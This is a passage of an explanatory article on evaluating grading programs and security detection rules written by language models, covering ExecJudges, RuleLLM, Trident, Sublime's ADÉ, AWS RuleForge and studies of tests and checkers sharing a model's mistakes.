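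| TREC-COVID (research abstracts) | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Without human grades, the programs roughly matched the judge on web passages up to 2022 and fell behind on the other collections. The 2019 to 2021 results are less independent because Agichtein and colleagues used those collections to develop the method. In a separate comparison on three later test collections, Sonnet graded one document at a time and agreed with NIST significantly more than the programs did on each.

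Human grades helped the programs considerably on web passages, and on the 2019 to 2021 collections more than half of the gain came from the first four grades. But the researchers picked examples of every grade, which requires knowing the grades in advance. When they used the top three results of a keyword search instead, agreement barely changed. The gains in the table therefore show what well-chosen examples can add, and a real assessor might gain less.

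Writing the programs costs between $0.17 and $0.49 per topic, and running them costs almost nothing. They become cheaper than the model judge once a topic has more than about 200 to 350 documents.

The three programs for a topic can also be wrong together. How often they disagreed had no clear relation to how well they matched NIST on that topic, so disagreement did not reveal the topics where they failed.

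### How meaning becomes a word list

*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) includes a program that GPT-5.5 wrote to score an argument's cogency, meaning roughly how well its premises support its conclusion. Unlike a model judge, the program can't follow an argument, so it checks for signs of one. It gives points for words that often introduce a premise ("because", "research"), a conclusion ("therefore") or an objection ("however"), for words from the question, and for a length of at least 40 words.

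A reply to the question "Should cities ban cars downtown?" might read, "Cars kill pedestrians downtown. A ban would keep cars away from them. Cities can prevent these deaths." The reasoning is easy to follow, but the reply scores 0 out of 10 because it contains none of the listed words for premises or conclusions. A longer text that contains the four words quoted above can score 10 even if its conclusion contradicts its evidence.

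The code also contains a plainer mistake. It counts the letters "so" as a sign of a conclusion, even inside other words. Changing "Cities can" to "Some cities can" therefore raises the score above zero. Someone could find this error by reading the code, but a similar one in a model judge would be much harder to locate.

Word lists can still work fairly well on average. The full program, which adds up 14 such scores, picked the better argument in 81% of 94 pairs, compared with 90% for GPT-5.5 judging directly. On health questions, where small omissions can matter a lot, the program scored 53% and GPT-5.5 scored 64%. Since the same model wrote the programs and acted as the judge, these gaps roughly indicate how much accuracy was lost in translating its judgment into code.

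ExecJudges made similar mistakes on real searches. For the query "what is cold bridging", one passage explained that heat and cold travel across any part of a wall that is not insulation. NIST's assessor and Sonnet both gave it a 2. Every program gave it a 0 because they all looked for phrases such as "cold bridge" or "thermal bridge", which the passage did not contain.

For the query "what is the name of a baby nurse", Sonnet gave a grade of 2 to a passage saying that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse", while the programs correctly gave it 0. Of 7,402 passages from 2022, ExecJudges without human grades misgraded 7.7% by two or more grades, and Sonnet misgraded 5.3% by that much. Many of these errors were made by only one of the two, so replacing a judge with programs can remove some of its mistakes while adding others.

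Fixing the programs one error at a time did not help much. After Agichtein and colleagues showed the model its programs' errors on the 16 graded passages, the revised programs' error rate on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%, but agreement with NIST on other passages changed by less than 0.01. An auditor who tests a corrected program only on the cases that prompted the correction would therefore overestimate the improvement.

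The researchers did not test how well people can read and check the programs, although readability is one of the main arguments for using them. They also did not test what happens when someone reads a published program and tailors documents to it. Dhole and colleagues identify this risk for their own programs, especially if developers use the scores to train models.

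## Signatures for malicious software packages and emails

A signature is a rule that checks for a pattern known from earlier attacks, such as a phrase in an email or a command in a program. Antivirus software, email filters and package scanners use signatures. Unlike the grading programs, a signature outputs only whether an item matches, so auditors who know which items are harmful can count its misses and false alarms directly.

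YARA is a common format for signatures that search files for text or bytes. A rule usually lists some strings and then gives a condition for how many of them must appear. This harmless example flags any file that contains both phrases:

```
rule office_party_flyer {
    strings:
        $food = "bring a dish"
        $hats = "paper hats"
    condition:
        all of them
}
```

Semgrep rules search source code and take its structure into account. The next example finds every call to Python's print function, because the three dots stand for any arguments:

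```
rules:
  - id: leftover-print
    languages: [python]
    severity: INFO
    message: Remove this before release.
    pattern: print(...)
```

A YARA rule that looked for the text "print(" would also match it inside a comment, a note in the code that the computer ignores. Semgrep skips comments when it reads a file as Python. Trail of Bits' *30 new Semgrep rules* (2024) demonstrates this with a file that contains the same command once as live code and once in a comment, and Semgrep reports only the live code.

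### From malicious packages to rules

In *Automatically Generating Rules of Malicious Software Packages via Large Language Model*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced RuleLLM, which uses GPT-4o to write both kinds of rule. Its raw material is malicious Python packages, bundles of code that programmers download from public sites and build into their own software. The researchers took 3,200 of them from a public collection and had 1,633 left after removing duplicates. RuleLLM then works as follows:

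1. Extract each package's code and its metadata, such as its name, version and description.
2. Group similar pieces of code, and cut them into functions and other blocks short enough for the model to read.
3. Show the model several similar blocks at once. It describes what looks malicious and drafts a rule, ideally one that doesn't depend on the details of a single package.
4. Ask the model to compare the draft with its own description and to merge overlapping rules.
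5. Compile the rule, which tests whether the YARA or Semgrep software can read it. If compiling fails, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.

The compiler is the only check from outside the model. Adding the compile-and-repair step raised GPT-4o's recall from 56.8% to 84.3%. But compiling a rule doesn't run it on a package, so a rule that matches nothing can still pass.

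### Good totals on a lopsided test

RuleLLM produced 763 rules. Zhang and colleagues tested them on the 1,633 malicious packages and on 500 of the most downloaded legitimate ones, and reported 85.2% precision and 91.8% recall. They also tried other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All these models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

A recall of 91.8% means the rules caught about 1,499 malicious packages. If those made up 85.2% of everything flagged, the rules also wrongly flagged about 260 of the 500 harmless packages. The table also shows this calculation for Claude's rules and compares both sets with a hypothetical rule that flags every package.

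| Rules | Recall | Precision | F1 | Harmless packages flagged, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4o | 91.8% | 85.2% | 88.4% | about 260 |
| Written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.9% | 77.3% | 85.6% | about 460 |
| Flag everything | 100% | 76.6% | 86.7% | 500 |

Flagging every package would score almost as well on F1 as GPT-4o's rules, and better than Claude's, because three-quarters of the test packages were malicious. On a public site where one package in 1,000 was malicious, GPT-4o's rules would raise about 570 alarms for each malicious package they caught, if their error rates stayed the same. Those rates might well be lower there, because the legitimate test packages averaged 3,052 lines of code, compared with 424 for the malicious ones, and longer code gives a pattern more chances to match by accident.

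Zhang and colleagues also compared RuleLLM with 7,415 existing rules written by people. The YARA rules had a recall of 23.4% and the Semgrep rules 32.0%, but only 380 of the 7,415 rules were designed for packages of this kind. The YARA figures also don't fit the test set. At that recall, a precision of 35.0% would mean about 710 false alarms, but the test set had only 500 harmless packages. The researchers may have calculated the figures differently, but the size of RuleLLM's lead is uncertain.

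The main test also reused the malicious packages from which GPT-4o had written the rules. In a separate test, the researchers wrote YARA rules from two packages in each group of similar ones and ran them on the rest of the group. The rules detected 90.3% of the remaining packages. This is better evidence that the rules can detect variants of known malware, but the test did not measure how well they detect unrelated malware.

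### Rules that never fire

The results for individual rules are much more uneven than the totals:

| | YARA | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Rules written | 452 | 311 |
| Rules with precision of roughly 97% or more | 278 | 158 |
| Rules that matched no malicious package | 65 | 62 |
| Share of rules matching fewer than ten malicious packages | 80% | 40% |

About 40 Semgrep rules also had a precision near zero, which means that almost everything they flagged was harmless.

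Of the 763 rules, 127 (17%) matched no malicious package. GPT-4o wrote the rules from packages in the same collection, so most of these 127 are probably translation errors that fail to match even the code they were meant to describe.

A rule that matches nothing in a test isn't necessarily broken. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) tested public YARA rules and left those with no matches out of the scoring, because they may target threats missing from the test files. But a rule should at least match the sample it was based on. *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2* (Botelho, 2026) describes testing eight rules against a piece of malware whose code Claude had examined before writing them. Four of the rules didn't fire until Claude revised them.

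Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, made this check routine. They had Gemini 3 Pro write rules about how Windows programs behave in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what they do. Gemini wrote 13,998 rules from 4,307 malicious programs. The researchers kept the 8,648 that compiled, matched the program they came from, flagged none of 7,006 harmless programs and ran without frequent errors or long delays.

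On programs from later months, the surviving rules had a recall of 94.2% and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless programs. They had flagged none of the harmless programs used to select them.

Turning the model's judgements into rules also removed some of its errors. When Gemini judged 1,000 recordings directly, it caught 96.2% of the malware but wrongly flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs. It flagged one harmless program partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. Judging one program at a time doesn't show how often harmless programs do this. A rule based on the same change flagged 158 of the 7,006 harmless programs, so the researchers could see that the change was a poor sign of malware and discard the rule.

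Most of the malware that the rules missed left very little activity in the recordings, in some cases because it had crashed. The rules also had more trouble with new families of malware. Even with Gemini deciding the uncertain cases, the system missed a larger share of new families than of known ones in 11 of 12 months, and in the worst month it missed 26% of the new families.

### How a few rules can carry the total

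Most of RuleLLM's YARA rules are narrow, but ten of them matched more than 100 malicious packages each. One rule about fake version numbers matched 568, or 35% of the collection. A package counts toward a rule set's recall if any rule matches it, so a few broad rules can produce high recall while the rest add little.

Suppose an auditor tests 100 rules on 1,000 malicious packages. One rule matches 600 of them, four others match 75 more each, and the remaining 95 match nothing new. Recall is 90%, and deleting the 95 rules wouldn't change it. If new malware lacks the pattern that the broadest rule matches, recall falls to 30%, even though the other 99 rules work as well as before. The auditor can measure this dependence by removing one rule at a time and recalculating recall.

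False alarms add up across a set of rules too. If each of 763 rules independently flagged one harmless package in 1,000, together they would flag 53% of harmless packages. RuleLLM's false alarms may instead come mainly from a few broad rules, but the calculation shows why testing rules one by one isn't enough.

One remedy is to require several matches before flagging a program. Saul and colleagues first sorted the 8,648 rules into 2,396 groups with similar names, so that near-copies counted once. The system flagged any program that matched more than six groups and used Gemini to classify those that matched one to six. This cut false alarms from 1.6% to 0.24% and lowered recall from 94.2% to 93.6%, but the system again relies on a model for some cases.

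### An email agent compared with human experts

Sublime Security, an email security company, has an AI agent called ADÉ (Autonomous Detection Engineer) that writes rules for catching malicious email. It drafts a rule from a single malicious message, checks the rule's syntax, tests it on that message, searches past email for other matches and revises the rule based on what it finds.

Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, compared ADÉ's rules with those of Sublime's human experts. They removed one human rule at a time from the agent's reference material, then gave the agent one malicious email that the missing rule would have caught. They ran the human rule and the agent's replacement on about 45,000 emails sent to Sublime for analysis over 14 days, and labelled the relevant ones by hand.

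The first of the study's three metrics is the cost of getting a rule that the software can read, which is the price of one attempt multiplied by the number of attempts. This was $1.51 to $5.13 per rule, for one to three attempts.

The second metric, robustness, estimates how easily small changes to an email would defeat a rule. A program inspects the rule's logic, rewarding general signals such as the sender's history and penalizing exact matches such as a particular web address. On the study's 100-point brittleness scale, the agent's rules averaged 69.1 and the human-written rules 68.8. Filar and Bertiger (2025), writing on the company's website, acknowledge that this method analyzes only the rule's text and doesn't test the rule on altered emails.

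The third metric scores detection. Let *f* be the number of emails a rule flags, *h* the number of those that are harmful, and *u* the number of harmful ones that no other rule in Sublime's collection catches:

*score* = ½ × (*h*/*f* + *u*/*f*)

The first fraction is precision, and the second rewards a rule for finding things that the others miss. Suppose 200 emails belong to one scam. A broad rule flags 160 emails, of which 150 are harmful and 120 are caught by no other rule, so it scores ½ × (0.94 + 0.75), or 0.84. A narrow rule flags five emails, all harmful and all missed by other rules, so it scores 1.0. The narrow rule scores higher even though it caught 2.5% of the scam emails and the broad one caught 75%, because the formula doesn't include the total of 200.

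The real results include similar cases. The table shows six of the 11 comparisons, followed by totals for all 11 and average scores. An email counts more than once in the totals if several rules caught it.

| Target of the rule | Harmful caught, human | Harmful caught, ADÉ | False alarms, human | False alarms, ADÉ | Score, human | Score, ADÉ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 | 35 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
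| PDF asking the victim to phone a scammer | 756 | 31 | 9 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Fake voicemail notice | 304 | 6 | 40 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Fake photo sharing | 231 | 202 | 9 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Free piano scam | 99 | 38 | 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Impersonation of Coinbase | 33 | 116 | 2 | 16 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| All 11 rules | 3,345 | 740 | 66 | 16 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The average scores are close, although the human rules caught four and a half times as many harmful emails as the agent's. Most of that gap comes from the business-fraud and PDF rules. On the other nine, the agent's rules caught about 65% as many harmful emails as the human rules. Precision over all 11 rules was almost the same, at 98.1% for the human rules and 97.9% for the agent's.

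The narrower rule scored higher even when the agent had written the broader one. The agent's Coinbase rule caught more than three times as many harmful emails as the human rule, and more than twice as many that no other rule caught, but it scored lower because it also raised 16 false alarms and overlapped more with other rules.

Bertiger and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat apples to oranges" because the agent saw one email, while the experts drew on a large collection and aimed to catch a whole type of attack. Filar and Bertiger also write that human-written rules generally had higher recall.

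### Leaving out the misses

Bertiger and colleagues chose not to estimate how many harmful emails the rules missed, because security teams rarely know about the attacks they failed to notice. They add that nobody had told the agent what its rules should catch beyond the one example, so it was unclear what would count as a miss.

The first reason is strong for live email, where nobody has a full list of attacks, but in this experiment the human rules provide a partial list. The human rule for fake voicemail notices caught 304 harmful emails. The agent's rule caught six in total, so it missed at least 298 of the 304. The human rule was the only one in the company's collection that caught 264 of the 304. Replacing it with the agent's rule would therefore have left at least 258 harmful emails unflagged by the collection, while raising the score from 0.83 to 0.92.

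Whether this matters depends on how the company uses the rule. A narrow rule with few false alarms can be a useful addition to a collection, because the broader rules keep running alongside it. The score is fairly well suited to deciding whether to add a rule, since it reflects how much of a reviewer's time the rule would waste and how much of what it flags is new. It is a poor guide to whether a rule can replace an existing one, or to how much of an attack gets through.

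Other evaluations have left out failures in different ways. According to *AutoPYara* (Ninan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the tests of AutoYara, an older rule generator that doesn't use a language model, covered only malware with familiar patterns, and the generator often fails on unfamiliar ones. Researchers can avoid this problem by staging the attacks themselves. Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this on Microsoft's cloud systems in *CTI-REALM*, so they knew which log entries a rule should find and could count misses. For real email, auditors can estimate misses by labelling a random sample of the messages the rules let through.

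Bertiger and colleagues work for Sublime, so the company evaluated its own product. They chose the human rules, the example emails and the scoring formula. They list 18 human rules but report results for only 11, and if the agent did worse on the other seven, the averages are too favorable. However, they acknowledge that the agent's rules are narrow, and they published the counts that show how narrow they are.

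Both sets of rules may also be less precise on ordinary email than they were in the test. People had sent the test emails to Sublime for analysis, so the share of attacks was probably higher than in an ordinary inbox, and precision tends to fall when attacks are rarer.

Precision now partly determines which of the agent's rules take effect. Sublime Security's product documentation, *ADÉ*, says that a person approves each rule by default, but customers can let rules go live automatically if their precision on past email passes a threshold, preset at 99%. Sublime Security cautions that precision can be misleadingly high when a rule has few matches. For example, a rule that is right only 90% of the time has a 73% chance of being right on its first three matches, which would give it a precision of 100%. In the 2025 study, a match usually led to further review, whereas a rule for malicious email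 that goes live automatically quarantines matching messages unless the customer changes the setting.

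## Amazon's web-attack rules and tests written by the same model

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses a language model to write rules that flag malicious web requests. Each rule must pass several checks and a human review before it goes live. Most of these checks are better at finding false alarms than missed attacks. Some also rely on the same family of models that wrote the rule, so they may repeat the same mistakes.

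*RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and explains why AWS built it. The US National Vulnerability Database listed more than 48,000 new software flaws in 2025. An AWS team writing rules by hand could cover fewer than one in 15 of the high-severity flaws.

### From a flaw's description to a rule

RuleForge starts from a Nuclei template, a structured file in which security researchers describe a flaw and give example requests that exploit it. One template describes a flaw that let outsiders read files on the server through an add-on for Jira, a project-tracking program. The resulting rule flags a request only if it goes to the add-on's vulnerable page and contains a sequence of characters that moves up through the server's folders.

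The system works as follows:

1. A model writes five candidate rules for the flaw, with its temperature set between 0.7 and 0.9 so that the candidates differ.
2. The model writes ten test requests, seven malicious and three benign. A candidate passes if it classifies at least eight correctly.
3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, reads the rule and the flaw's description and estimates how likely the rule is to miss attacks or raise false alarms.
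4. RuleForge runs the rule on real web traffic, using a random sample of up to five billion records a month. The rule must match requests from 10 to 500 internet addresses.
5. RuleForge looks up those addresses in threat-intelligence sources, which record known attackers. More than 70% must have a malicious label.
6. A security engineer reviews the rule.

If a candidate fails a check, the model receives an explanation and tries again, up to five times. The traffic and address checks apply only to rules that don't inspect the body of a request, where AWS considers false alarms most likely.

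A flaw without a Nuclei template gets no rule. Garg and colleagues tried to cover such flaws by giving the system ten descriptions in ordinary text, mostly database entries. The system wrote rules for eight of the flaws, and human evaluators judged four of those rules usable. They most often rejected a rule because no rule based on web requests could have detected the flaw.

### Which checks can reveal a missed attack

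| Check | Can it reveal missed attacks? | Can it reveal false alarms? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten model-written tests | Yes, if the model thinks of the kind of attack that the rule misses | Yes, but with only three benign requests |
| Confidence score | Perhaps, but nobody has measured this | Yes, to a moderate degree |
| Number of matching addresses | Only if the rule matches almost nothing | Yes, if the rule is very broad |
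| Reputation of those addresses | No | Yes, indirectly |
| Human review | Yes, if the engineer notices the gap | Yes |

The tests allow two errors because the model sometimes labels its own test requests wrongly. A rule can miss two of the seven malicious requests, or flag two of the three benign ones, and still pass. Even a rule that catches all seven could plausibly miss a third of all attacks.

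Writing several candidates also makes it more likely that a bad rule will pass by luck. Suppose a rule misses half of all attacks but never raises a false alarm. It has a 23% chance of catching at least five of seven randomly chosen attacks. If the model writes five such rules and each faces different test requests, there is a 72% chance that at least one passes.

The traffic check rejects rules that match fewer than ten addresses. This can catch a rule that is too narrow to work, but it would also reject a good rule for a flaw that nobody is currently exploiting. If a rule matches ten or more addresses, the check considers only the requests that the rule flagged. Suppose 1,000 known malicious addresses are exploiting a flaw. A rule that matches 400 of them passes, and so does a rule that matches only 40 and misses the other 96%.

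An address's reputation is also an imperfect guide to false alarms, because it describes the sender rather than the request. A known attacker can send a harmless request, and a new attacker may not be on any list. A rule that matches 500 addresses can pass with up to 149 that have no malicious label.

A human reviewer can compare the rule with the flaw's description and notice that something is missing. *Beyond the Syntax* (2026) asked security experts to examine model-written rules for network traffic. In the simplest scenario, the experts marked 70% of the rules as flawed or in need of changes, and were more confident in these judgements than in any other scenario. One expert noticed that a rule looked for one network protocol while its message described an attack on another. Garg and colleagues don't report how often AWS's engineers reject a rule or what they find, but they say AWS limited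 how many flaws RuleForge processed to avoid overwhelming its reviewers.

AWS gives false alarms more weight than missed attacks, because a false alarm marks an ordinary user as an attacker. This is reasonable for a company with so much legitimate traffic, but it makes a rule's approval weak evidence that the rule catches most attacks.

### What the confidence score measures

Claude estimates the probability that each rule fails to flag some of the malicious requests in the flaw's description, and the probability that the rule targets something that merely tends to accompany the flaw. RuleForge subtracts each estimate from one to get a sensitivity score and a specificity score, then multiplies the two scores to get an overall confidence score. If Claude's estimates are 20% and 10%, the overall score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

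A rule needs a sensitivity score of at least 0.5 and a specificity score of at least 0.7. A rule can therefore pass when Claude estimates a 50% chance that it misses some of the described attacks, but not when Claude estimates the same chance that it targets the wrong feature.

Garg and colleagues evaluated the overall score on 100 rules, using two measures. The first, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct rule scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. RuleForge's AUROC was 0.75, so the incorrect rule scores higher in one of every four such pairs.

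The other measure, expected calibration error, compares the scores with how often the rules are correct. It groups rules with similar scores, finds the gap between each group's average score and its share of correct rules, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a group of ten rules has an average score of 0.8 and six are correct, its gap is 0.2. The average gap was 0.17, so the share of correct rules among those scored 0.8 might be about 63% or 97%.

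The researchers judged whether each of the 100 rules was correct by the reputation of the addresses it matched. That check can't detect most missed attacks, so the results don't show whether the score can predict them, even though half of the score is meant to. If Claude correctly warned that a rule would miss most attacks, but the few addresses the rule matched were all malicious, the evaluation would count Claude's low score as a mistake.

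The researchers also generated rules for 50 flaws with and without the confidence score. Both versions produced the same number of correct rules, but the version with the score produced 67% fewer false-positive rules and 71% fewer rules that matched no addresses. These are percentages of rules, not requests, and the paper gives no totals, so a 67% reduction could mean a fall from 30 false-positive rules to 10, or from 3 to 1.

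The number of correct rules didn't change, so the score probably helped mainly by removing bad rules rather than fixing them. The version with the score also gave the model written criticism of its rules, while the other version reported only how many tests each rule had passed. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of the score from that of the criticism.

The researchers compared Claude's reasoning with an expert's on nine rules, and the two matched on six. In one case, both noted that a pattern was too loose and would catch harmless requests. On the other three rules, Claude was overconfident and missed limitations that the expert found. With so few rules, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%. Garg and colleagues note that flipping a coin for each rule would produce at least six matches 25% of the time, although beating a coin flip is a low standard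 for matching an expert's written criticism.

The wording of the questions made a large difference. When asked to state its confidence while writing a rule, the model always answered between 0.7 and 0.9, which didn't help separate good rules from bad ones. Asking about the probability of a specific problem worked better than asking whether the rule was correct.

### When the tests repeat the rule's mistake

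Suppose a flaw affects two pages of a website, and the model overlooks the second when it reads the description. It writes a rule and seven malicious test requests that cover only the first page. The rule passes every test but misses every attack on the second page. If the model that produces the confidence score misreads the description in the same way, the score won't reveal the problem either.

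*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a common-mode failure. When code and tests are based on the same misunderstanding, the code passes the tests even though it is wrong. Having a separate agent write the tests helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the misunderstanding, for instance from the original code or the reasoning behind it. Two agents that use the same model may still misread the description in the same way.

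Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much worse a model's tests are when it has already seen faulty code. They used Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. Most of these models are small, so the detection rates are a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do.

Each model wrote ten programs for every task in three standard collections of Python problems. The researchers kept the programs that ran but gave wrong answers, except those that failed more than half of the collection's own tests. If several remained for a task, they chose the one that failed the fewest tests, because its fault was the hardest to find.

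They then asked for tests in two ways. In one, the conversation already contained the request to write the program, followed by the faulty program as the model's reply. In the other, a new conversation contained only the task description. A set of tests counted as detecting the fault if at least one of its tests failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

Tests that models wrote after seeing the faulty code detected about 14% of faults, compared with 25% for tests they wrote from the description alone. All five models did worse after seeing the code, by 7.9 percentage points (Llama) to 17.7 (GPT-4.1-mini).

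In a related experiment without the earlier conversation, the researchers gave models the faulty code, the description, or both. Models given both did only 1.9 points better than models given just the code, and 13.2 points worse than models given just the description. When given both, the models seem to have relied on the code and largely ignored the description.

Many of the tests used inputs that the faulty program got wrong, but they gave the wrong answer as the expected one. The equivalent for a web-attack rule would be a test containing an attack that the model has labelled benign and the rule lets through. The rule would pass that test because of its mistake.

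When the researchers asked Claude Haiku to question and revise its tests, it wrote 7,789, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but those tests found fewer faults. Asking models to reason step by step or to summarize the code first didn't help either. The share of code that the tests ran doesn't explain the difference in faults found, since it was above 95% for nearly every method that included the description.

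RuleForge may avoid part of this problem. Garg and colleagues say the model bases its test requests on the examples in the flaw's description, but they don't say whether it can also see the candidate rule. The experiment suggests it shouldn't see the rule. The confidence score is more exposed to the problem because Claude has to read the rule to judge it.

### Writing the tests first

Writing tests before the rule, in a separate conversation, is an easy precaution, and Konstantinou and colleagues' results support it. Doing so helped even when they made the task descriptions vaguer. But tests written this way missed three-quarters of the faults. The researchers had chosen subtle faults, so this isn't a typical miss rate, but it shows that a model working only from a description can overlook a lot. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly found that working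 out the expected answers from the description improved fault detection, but people still had to check the tests.

The benefit may be largest when the rule's author has left something out. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) compared tests that models wrote freely with tests tied to the requirements in a specification. On tasks with requirements that were easy to omit, freely written tests raised the share of correct programs to at most 62%, while tests tied to the specification raised it to 100%. When a program passed all its freely written tests, it was correct about half the time.

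In four further tasks of this kind, every model omitted a required check every time. On eight tasks that depended on getting an algorithm right, the researchers found no bugs in 45 programs for either kind of test to catch. An omitted requirement is equivalent to a coverage gap in a safety rule. This suggests that RuleForge should list every page and input that the flaw's description mentions and write at least one test for each. That wouldn't help if the description were incomplete.

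### Using a different model

RuleForge uses Claude both to write rules and to score them. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the scores and suggest trying another family of models. How much this would help depends on whether different models make different mistakes.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs written by language models fail on the same inputs, using 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models each wrote five programs for every combination of five programming languages and three prompt styles. The researchers removed programs that failed basic tests before comparing the failures of the rest.

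If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests independently, they should share about *F*₁*F*₂/*T* failures. For example, two independent programs that each fail three of ten tests should share 0.9 failures on average. The researchers subtracted the expected number of shared failures from the actual number and divided by the standard deviation, which is 0.7 in this example. If the programs fail the same three tests, the score is (3 − 0.9)/0.7 = 3, the highest possible with ten tests. Independent programs would score zero on average.

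The real average was 2.04 on ordinary inputs, with ten tests per problem. On average, 65.9% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, such as the largest input allowed, the average was 3.39. The maximum score is the square root of *T* − 1, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. As a share of the maximum, the overlap rose from about 68% to 77%. Some of the overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, but a second program would be most useful on the hard ones.

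The researchers also had groups of programs vote on each answer. A single program passed every test 88% of the time on average, and a vote among five programs raised this to 91%. Groups that mixed models achieved 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, compared with 24% for groups from one model. The best single model, at 98%, did better than any mixed group.

Even programs that failed on different inputs often had the same underlying error. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the programs wrongly relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, instead of how its contents were arranged.

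People have this problem too. Nogueira and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written by separate teams often failed on the same inputs.

Checking someone else's answer is a different task from writing one independently. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied checking with 37 open models and nine sets of questions, on subjects including mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They measured the gain in accuracy from keeping only the answers that the checking model accepted. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 75% of the accepted answers are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points.

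Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked its own answers. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own answers were more similar to those of the model they were checking. Models that were better at answering questions didn't gain more from checking themselves, so self-checking may not become more useful as models improve.

Lu and colleagues also found that checking helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual knowledge. Judging a web-attack rule requires both following the rule's logic and knowing how the affected software behaves. A different model may be less useful for checking facts about the software.

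*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, found that every checker was more likely to accept a wrong answer if it had produced that answer itself, even though the answers weren't labeled with the model that wrote them. The analysis allowed for differences in how often the checkers accepted answers overall and in how easy each model's errors were to miss.

A weak checker from another model family isn't much help, though. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models on difficult mathematics, and Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't identify the errors made by the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

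*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared two reviews by the same model with two reviews by different models. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One review by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%).

GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, so this doesn't prove that the variety mattered. The mixed pair found only slightly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The same-model reviews found 56, 37 and 29 errors in three rounds, and the main comparison used the best round. On code, the same-model reviewer had a higher F1 score (40.7%) than GPT-5.4 (37.2%). The mixed pair still missed 65 of the 150 errors.

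Writing the tests in a different formal language gives a smaller benefit. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn descriptions of programs into formal specifications. When two specifications were both wrong, they were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time if they used the same language and 21.9% if they used different ones. On a second set of tasks, the figures were 10.1% and 5.7%.

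For RuleForge, a strong model from another family would probably be a better judge than Claude. But agreement between the two models would be much weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, especially on unusual attacks.

### Testing on real mistakes and real attacks

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, found that tests built mainly with language models were much worse at catching people's programming mistakes than models' mistakes. The models' errors were more alike than people's. The researchers also took model-written programs that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a popular benchmark, and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

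Adding tests of the same kind has a limited effect. Ma and colleagues estimate that *n* tests are equivalent to only *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, where *ρ* is the correlation between the tests' results. Suppose each test has a 20% chance of exposing a fault and *ρ* is 0.1. Seven tests would then find about 62% of faults, compared with 79% if they were independent. A hundred tests would find 87%, and no number of tests would find more than about 89%.

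To address this, they showed a model correct and incorrect programs that people had submitted to contest sites, and had it write tests based on the differences. On 270 recent problems, 50 such tests detected 90.6% of faulty programs, compared with 81.1% for tests with random inputs. The model's tests rejected every known faulty program for 32.6% of problems, about twice as many as the random tests. For the other two-thirds, at least one faulty program passed all the tests.

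Real attacks also come from many people and tools, so recorded attacks probably vary more than seven requests from one model. Researchers already use recordings to test model-written rules for Suricata, an open-source program that inspects network traffic. *RuleAutoPilot* (2026) ran model-written rules and the corresponding expert rules on the same recordings of malware traffic to measure what share of the malicious connections the new rules caught. If the system wrote no rule for a recording, it scored zero, so the results counted missing rules as well as rules that failed to catch attacks. *GRIDAI* (2025) also used expert rules for comparison and added traffic from a recent cyber-defense exercise.

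Recordings are a weaker test of rules if the model used them to write those rules, and RuleLLM's main test also had this weakness. *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (2026) reports that its rules detected 81.5% of attacks with no false alarms. The rules caught every attack they were written from, and the system couldn't write rules for the other 18.5%.

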